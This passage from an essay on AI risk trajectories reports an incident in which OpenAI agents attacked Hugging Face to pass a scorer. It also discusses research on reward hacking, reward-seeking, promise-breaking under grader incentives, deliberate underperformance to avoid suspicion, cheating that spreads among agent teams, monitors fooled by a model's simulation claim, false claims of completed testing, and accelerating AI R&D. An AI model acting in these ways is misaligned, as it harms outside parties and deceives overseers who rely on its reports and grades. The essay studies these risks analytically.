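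The damage was small mostly because the agents' aims required little damage and the agents ran out of time. Agents trying to keep control of as many computers as possible would have had more than a week before OpenAI intervened. The incidents are therefore reassuring about what present models try to do, but much less reassuring about whether companies could stop a model that tried to do something worse.

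### "Same misalignment, more capability"

Dario Amodei drew a more worrying conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that a swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage". He feared that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and used the argument to support a plan to slow development.

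Ajeya Cotra, who had also studied the incident, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that companies needed to slow the pace, though he did not endorse the forecast in that post.

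Amodei's argument is compatible with the reassuring one, because his is about the next models and not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei assumes that limited ability kept the damage down, which is only partly true, since the agents also had no reason to do more. A more capable swarm with the same aim might fool the scorer directly, without attacking an outside company. It might also find a far more harmful way to get a passing score, and use it just as readily. Amodei forecasts what a swarm could do, not how likely it is to do it, and a swarm trying to pass a test would have little reason to seize the whole internet.

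His assumption about capability has the most support. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built to test hacking skills. A single flaw in widely used software can also expose a huge number of machines at once. But a simulated network is much smaller than the internet, and the July swarm used hundreds of agents, plus credentials that people had left in public, to get into one company.

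Keeping control of a botnet would be harder still. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. Most machines in a botnet could not run a frontier model, so a swarm of agents directing one would still depend on the developer's computers, and the developer could stop the swarm by ending its runs. To persist, the swarm would need to capture enough specialised chips or leave behind malicious software that could spread and adapt without it, and the July attack demonstrated neither ability.

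The forecast also depends on how quickly defences improve. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that using AI to counter a rogue AI had failed its first real test. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate the attack with OpenAI's tools, safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they switched to a Chinese open-weight model that would help. That is embarrassing, but it was a problem of access, which OpenAI has since addressed by adding Hugging Face to a programme for trusted defenders.

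Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. Its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was a simulation.

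According to OpenAI, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In July, that reduction would have meant about seven agents joining the attack instead of 700 if they had acted independently, but they did not. One agent set up the main message board, and at the height of the attack more than 90% of the agents active on it quickly joined in. A safeguard that stops most agents could still fail if the few it misses can recruit others.

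Amodei's remaining assumption, that misalignment will stay about the same, is the hardest to check. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra attacked outsiders more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The evidence doesn't support a general trend, so assuming no change is reasonable for a forecast of a few months, but not much further ahead.

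If the forecast came true in full, the result would be catastrophic harm but not extinction. Even $900 billion of damage is less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, and less than the $1 trillion that Carlsmith considered far short of the end of human control. People could die if hospitals or power companies lost their systems, but the survivors could disconnect and rebuild the affected machines.

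A takeover of the internet would be more dangerous if AI systems used it to keep running after people tried to shut them down. They could keep gaining money, computers and influence while governments were trying to restore basic services. To do this, the systems would need an aim that outlasted their original task, and none of the investigations found one. Amodei expected the damage to keep growing beyond his figure only if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

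## Whether the alignment of present models carries over to stronger ones

Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, and their successors may behave well too, since the same companies will build them by similar methods. In that case the hazard stays low as capability rises, and the trajectory risk is much smaller than Hubinger thinks. But if alignment does not carry over, years of good behaviour by earlier models are weak evidence of how the models that could do the most damage will behave.

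### How good behaviour could fail to carry over

Much of a frontier model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated scorer called a grader rates each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. But a grader rewards only what it can detect. If it scores programs by running tests, a program that solves the problem gets the same score as one that merely outputs the expected answers. Researchers call the second kind of success reward hacking. Developers can penalise the cheating that a monitor detects, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

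Even a model that never cheats may have learned something other than what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviours looked the same until the coin was somewhere else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 environments unlike the ones the agents had trained in. They found that salient features drove how the agents' behaviour generalised, so what an agent learns to pursue depends partly on what stands out to it.

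A stronger model will meet more situations that its training didn't cover, because its own abilities create them. For example, a model that can't disable its monitor never gets a reward or a penalty for doing so. When a later model is able to disable its monitor, its developers have to hope that what it learned elsewhere extends to this case.

People will also find it harder to check stronger models' work. The system that Amodei expects would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work at 10 to 100 times human speed and run as millions of copies. Computers can check some of its results, such as formal proofs, but not whether a research strategy is wise or a design for the next model is safe. A grader that can't judge these things will reward whatever looks convincing.

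Developers can correct most mistakes today by retraining a model or withdrawing it. This works only as long as the model can't stop them. A model with the wrong aim would have a reason to try, because retraining would make it less likely to achieve that aim.

### The first model that could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their case on this last point. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the future into "Before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, and "After", when an AI system could do both. Developers can experiment safely only Before, but their methods have to work After, when a serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

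The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares place present models in "Before", the period when AI is not yet able to kill everyone. They agree with Hubinger about direct risk but are far more pessimistic than he is about trajectory risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but the probe then has to work in conditions they could only imitate, and they can't bring it back for repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to go wrong, and they compare it to evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar contains energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. Nobody who had studied only early humans would have predicted this, because early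 humans had no way to make sweeteners.

No test can completely remove the gap between Before and After. A test might persuade a model that it has the power to take over, but a model capable of taking over may also be good at recognising tests. The gap does not show that alignment will fail to carry over, though. Some space probes work the first time. To get from the premise that alignment must work without a full test to the conclusion that everyone dies, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that dangerous errors are likely and will stay hidden until it is too late.

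There may be no single moment when After begins, either. Whether a model can overpower humanity depends on humanity's defenses, which could include slightly weaker AI systems that still do what people want. A misaligned model might also overestimate its chances and try too early. Such overconfidence is plausible, since OpenAI's agents were wrong about how the scorer worked when they attacked Hugging Face. A failed attempt would be frightening, but it would give developers the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to lack.

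### Models that side with the grader

Researchers can now measure one hidden error, a tendency to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model might see that it could make a program pass by writing in the expected answers, but write an honest program only because it thinks a grader would probably catch the cheating. On an ordinary test, this model would look the same as one that never considered cheating.

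Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation company Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested whether models follow a grader's preferences or users' preferences when the two conflict. They took four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second version swapped these preferences. If a model's style changed to match the grader's supposed preference in both versions, it was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

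Højmark and colleagues repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and with fictional EU laws in place of the users. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority the grader was set against. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. The increase was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others.

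Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
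|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The right-hand column is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because researchers who looked only at models that expected a grade for honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9%. They might have concluded that training had made o3 more honest. The late checkpoint showed the same sensitivity in another test, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

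These checkpoints came from a single training run and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, unlike the long projects where misalignment would matter most. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Perhaps Olmo's training was too different from o3's to produce reward-seeking. The method might also have failed on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

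Other companies' models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

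A model that aims for good grades is not obviously dangerous, and it might be quite easy to manage while somebody is grading it. The danger grows when nobody is grading it, or when it can fool or take control of the grader, and people expect these conditions with stronger models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a less dramatic danger as the main one in the near term, which is that such models would try to do well only at work that people can check, and so would fail to help humanity get safely through the next stages of AI development.

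### Why training can spread a trait

Whether reward-seeking keeps growing depends on what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a framework for calculating this by breaking the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it. The framework implies that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

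Training on more varied tasks could favor reward-seeking reasoning. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task instead of one, with the same total number of attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task now gets a hundredth of the practice, but working out what the grader wants is still useful on every attempt. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which enough task variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. This is only a hypothesis about real training, because the mathematical model leaves out nearly everything else that shapes a language model.

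If it holds, training in more varied situations may fix one problem and worsen another. More variety is the usual fix for a mistake like the one in the coin game, because running to the right stops earning reward. But correctly guessing what the grader wants earns reward on every task, so more variety won't discourage that habit and may make it more common.

Early measurements of a trait can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviour before reinforcement learning did predict behaviour afterwards, but that its frequency could change dramatically. According to the report, each batch of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to both how often it appears and how much better than average it scores. A habit that appears in 1% of attempts can therefore gain as much as one that appears in 20%, if its scoring advantage is twenty times as large. If the odds of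 a habit doubled seven times during training, it would go from 1% of attempts to 56%.

A fault found in 1% of tests may not stay at that rate, but it may be possible to forecast how alignment will change. Beam's developers predicted changes in a behaviour more accurately by combining its starting frequency with its scoring advantage than by using frequency alone.

### The same model in a group

Alignment can fail to carry over even when the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most based on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

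Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents worked in teams and could read what their teammates had submitted, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when there was nothing to read yet, 33% cheated, which Vaid traced to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

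An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied the idea. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than these rejections, provided they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, and 82% cheated if it showed that the system had accepted it.

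OpenAI's agents behaved in much the same way in July, when hundreds of them joined an attack they recognised as wrong. A developer that tests its model one copy at a time could miss this. Future systems will probably work in larger groups than present ones, so even an accurate test of a single agent would miss some of the relevant behaviour.

Vaid's results also give several reasons for optimism. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so capable models don't inevitably copy the cheating they see. This may not reflect a stable difference between companies, though, because in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more readily than GPT-5.5. The effect was also mostly short-lived. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents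 that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

That last result is evidence against the more alarming possibility Redwood Research raises, that models that start out unambitious influence one another during use until they share a long-term, misaligned aim. But Vaid's agents worked on short problems and had little to pass on to one another. Agents that share a memory for months would have far more opportunity to develop such an aim.

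### The case for learning from each generation

Many alignment researchers accept that the first model able to overpower humanity has to be safe, yet reject the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agreed that there may be no second chance after a catastrophic failure, but argued that people can still learn useful things from experiments and failures with weaker systems. On this view, developers can study each generation of models, correct the problems they find and apply the lessons to a successor that is only somewhat stronger, so they don't have to leap from harmless models to a superintelligence.

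This argument is stronger when the steps between models are smaller. Task length grew seventeenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, an average factor of about 2.6 for each of the three steps between the four models compared earlier. A researcher who has studied a model that can work for two days may have a reasonable idea of how one that can work for a week will behave. But some abilities arrive quite suddenly, and the steps would get larger if AI systems took over AI research and developers had less time between steps.

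There is some evidence that correction works. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated PyPI incident, although OpenAI's Astra did worse than its predecessors in a different test. The methods are also improving. Hu and colleagues developed a training technique called GRAFT, which steers whatever the model learns from a detected cheat into separate parameters that the developers delete after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect, whereas the ordinary method of penalising detected cheats tends to encourage it. Hu and colleagues have tried GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

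The most encouraging result is that good behaviour can spread between subjects, just as bad behaviour can. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an OpenAI experiment that compared two models trained with the same amount of computing. For one model, the researchers replaced 5% of the usual training with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and related qualities, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9 percentage points.

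Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the special conversations to health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating in programming. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement that still leaves plenty of cheating. When they kept a set of conversations about difficult situations but rewarded general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement on a representative sample of tests, so the conversations were not enough by themselves.

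OpenAI's released models have also improved on these traits, from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This is direct evidence against the idea that alignment must get worse as models get stronger. However, openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits, and a strategy of fixing mistakes as they appear depends most on that trait.

Samyani and Jozdien, working outside OpenAI, reproduced the main results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026). They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

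Some of these gains could occur without the models having better aims. A model that had learned to please graders would also do better on honesty tests once it learned that graders like honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint did. It could also apply what it learned in health to programming. This explanation is harder to believe when a model resists later attempts to corrupt it. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one of their improved models to give bad medical advice, and its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. But that comparison can't show whether the special conversations or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

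Stronger models could also help people solve the alignment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose a race to build human-level AI. Alignment researchers need capable models to study, since it is often hard to tell whether findings about weak models apply to stronger ones. Capable models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the plan may be obsolete, because OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for it in 2024.

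The first half of that argument also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because if findings about weak models often don't generalise, developers will know least about the model whose alignment matters most. The second half depends on whether people can check the research. A model can safely run experiments or search code for flaws, because others can repeat the experiment or confirm the flaw. But a reward-seeking model asked whether its successor is safe would give the answer most likely to satisfy its reader, who may be unable to check it independently.

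### What evidence would separate the two views

Højmark and colleagues' method could settle part of the dispute about OpenAI's results. Researchers could give the models trained on beneficial conversations the same invented documents about what graders reward. If these models kept their promises even when they believed that the grader rewarded breaking them, the training would have changed more than their guesses about the grader. Testing fully trained models from several generations in this way would show whether safety training removes reward-seeking and whether reward-seeking returns as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. The method may stop working on sufficiently capable models, which might notice that their beliefs were planted.

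Before training a stronger model, a developer could also forecast how often particular faults will appear, including in situations left out of training, and later publish how the forecast compared with the results. If such forecasts stayed accurate over large jumps in capability, this would support learning by iteration. Surprises that appeared only above a certain level of ability would support Yudkowsky and Soares, even if each one was harmless.

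Another test would compare work that a model expects people to check closely with work that it doesn't. Experts could spend weeks examining a random sample of research that would normally get a quick look. If the model didn't know about the sample and was equally careful in both kinds of work, a desire for approval alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

All of this evidence would come from Before, so the two sides would still disagree about how much it proves. Bad results could show that present methods are inadequate while there was still time to change them, but good results could never fully show that a model would behave well once it had the power to do otherwise. This makes it hard to decide what evidence to wait for. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much more significant government action would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed then. Weaker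 models will probably provide that evidence in time if Christiano is right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the clearest evidence would be a failure that killed everyone.

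## How present models speed up the building of stronger ones

Researchers may have little time to collect such evidence, because companies already use present models to build the next ones. A model can affect trajectory risk in this way just by being useful to the people who build its successor, even if it is neither dangerous nor misaligned.

### One turn of the loop

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), the name for this loop, has a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which no system can do yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses it loosely, for AI that helps to speed up AI research, and reports that Anthropic saw "early signs" of this. RSI in the loose sense is already happening.

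At Anthropic, researchers choose what to improve, and Claude writes the code for their experiments, runs it and reports the results. Staff use models heavily to generate data, according to Axios, so a new model can learn partly from its predecessor's output. Claude also helps keep training running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days.

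Once the new model works, staff use it for the next round, often before it is released to the public. They used Model 2 this way with no plan to release it. People still set the goals and judge the results, and how fast the loop can go depends largely on how long they keep doing both.

### Why ten times faster can mean 2.7 times faster

Suppose AI makes 70% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 37, with seven days for the accelerated part and 30 for the rest. The whole goes 2.7 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

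overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that goes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 3.3, while extending the tenfold gain to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3. So beyond a certain point, a model that writes code faster helps much less than one that can take over what people still do. Anthropic already ran into this limit when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it.

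Progress could keep accelerating if each generation of models speeds up the research behind the next. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to less than 24 months no matter how many there are. The pattern would have to break at some point, since nobody can train a frontier model in a few minutes. But by then a company might have gone through several generations in a few weeks.

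Each generation of models takes less time to build than the last only if AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose one generation takes 12 months, and each new one requires twice as much research as the one before. If AI makes research four times as fast with each generation, the next one takes six months. If AI only doubles the speed each time, every generation takes 12 months.

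The speedup also depends on whether AI can shorten all of the work. Suppose two of the first 12 months go to training and testing that AI can't shorten, while the time for the remaining work halves with each generation. The first four generations then take 12, 7, 4.5 and 3.25 months, and later ones eventually take about two months each. The tenth generation arrives after 40 months, compared with just under 24 if all the work halved. The speedup has a limit in this case, but a new generation every two months would still leave very little time for safety research.

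Several things could stay slow, including human judgement about which research is worth doing, growth in the computing power available for experiments, and the building of chips and power stations.

### What Anthropic has measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

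Claude is best at experiments in which someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

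Claude agents have also run a longer project, designing every experiment themselves. Anthropic asked them to find out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

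Research judgement is the most likely bottleneck, and Anthropic has tried to measure it in models. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can improve on some human mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they could direct the research.

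### How much faster the whole process has become

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. The closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

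*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment by a small METR team. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

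AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding is specifically about performance on well-defined tasks, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure falls from around 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The lower figure may be a better guide to trajectory risk, which depends on the pace of the whole field.

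The case for a lasting acceleration rests partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. As Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos, which wouldn't compound, and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models fit a lasting acceleration much better. But outsiders can't check most of the case for it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks.

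Doubling the overall pace requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages:

1. Capability comes from training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
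2. Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labour speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps about tenfold.

Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. On this estimate, bottlenecks are already so strong that a tenfold gain for researchers only doubles the pace of progress.

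The calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't also give its researchers unusually large amounts of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To triple software progress with no extra computing, labour would have to rise about 7.4-fold. If Anthropic also doubled its experimental computing, a rise of about 4.2-fold would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

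METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends more on how many chips a company can buy, and a chip shortage would slow it. But AI might still be the underlying cause if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it worth having.

### The threshold of a doubled pace

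Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research, which a risk report has to assess. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, but not necessarily all of it, so even Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share might be high enough.

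In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the rating, mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

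By August, partial automation was the main issue. In its public report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and so judged, with less confidence than before, that it hadn't reached the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but readers of the public report couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

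In its November review, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR still called the catastrophic risk low. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about the speed of development, and a company can reach it with models that aren't yet dangerous.

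On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold.

A forecast can give an earlier warning than a benchmark, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw.

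### How a faster loop changes the risk

If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, developers would reach each new level of capability sooner, with about as much safety knowledge as they would have had without the speedup. If AI doubled the pace of capability research but made safety research only 1.3 times as fast, developers would gain about a third less safety knowledge with each generation of models.

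The second case seems more likely. AI helps most where researchers can score whether an idea works, as they can with programming speed or benchmark performance. Parts of safety research can also be scored, including the agents' work on how to supervise a stronger model. But developers have no score for whether a model would behave well after gaining the power to resist correction.

Models could also pass their faults on to the models they help build. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. It doesn't claim to know whether this will happen, and it considers the opposite possible too. Well-aligned models might find better safety methods than people have, or stop development if they can't.

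Ordinary carelessness could be enough to start the decline. Mythos 5 has claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't, and if it did this while checking a successor's training data, errors in the data could end up in the successor. Human reviewers can catch such errors, but they are already a bottleneck, so a company in a hurry has a reason to automate their work. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a test on old changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. That is useful, but a reviewer similar to the model that wrote the code may miss the same errors.

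According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of its work. The company plans to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This could help a lot against sabotage or theft, but it would help less against a mistake that the searching model also fails to recognise.

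### Where the loop could lead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the relationship between computing and capability holds for only another year or two. His colleague Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's assessment a more important update about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face. Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people surprised by the result should have believed the companies earlier. But a single estimate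 of the current pace can't show that the pace will keep rising, which would take several measurements with the effect of extra computing removed.

A forecast far below Clark's wouldn't make the trajectory safe. Even a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion (a runaway form of the loop) by the end of 2028 would be a strong reason to prepare for one.

Anthropic thinks AI will probably do most of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results. It regards a fully closed loop as plausible and a stall as unlikely, because none of its measurements have leveled off. This is limited evidence, since growth can look exponential until shortly before it flattens, and a bottleneck may not appear until AI has removed the ones before it.

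### The sceptics' evidence

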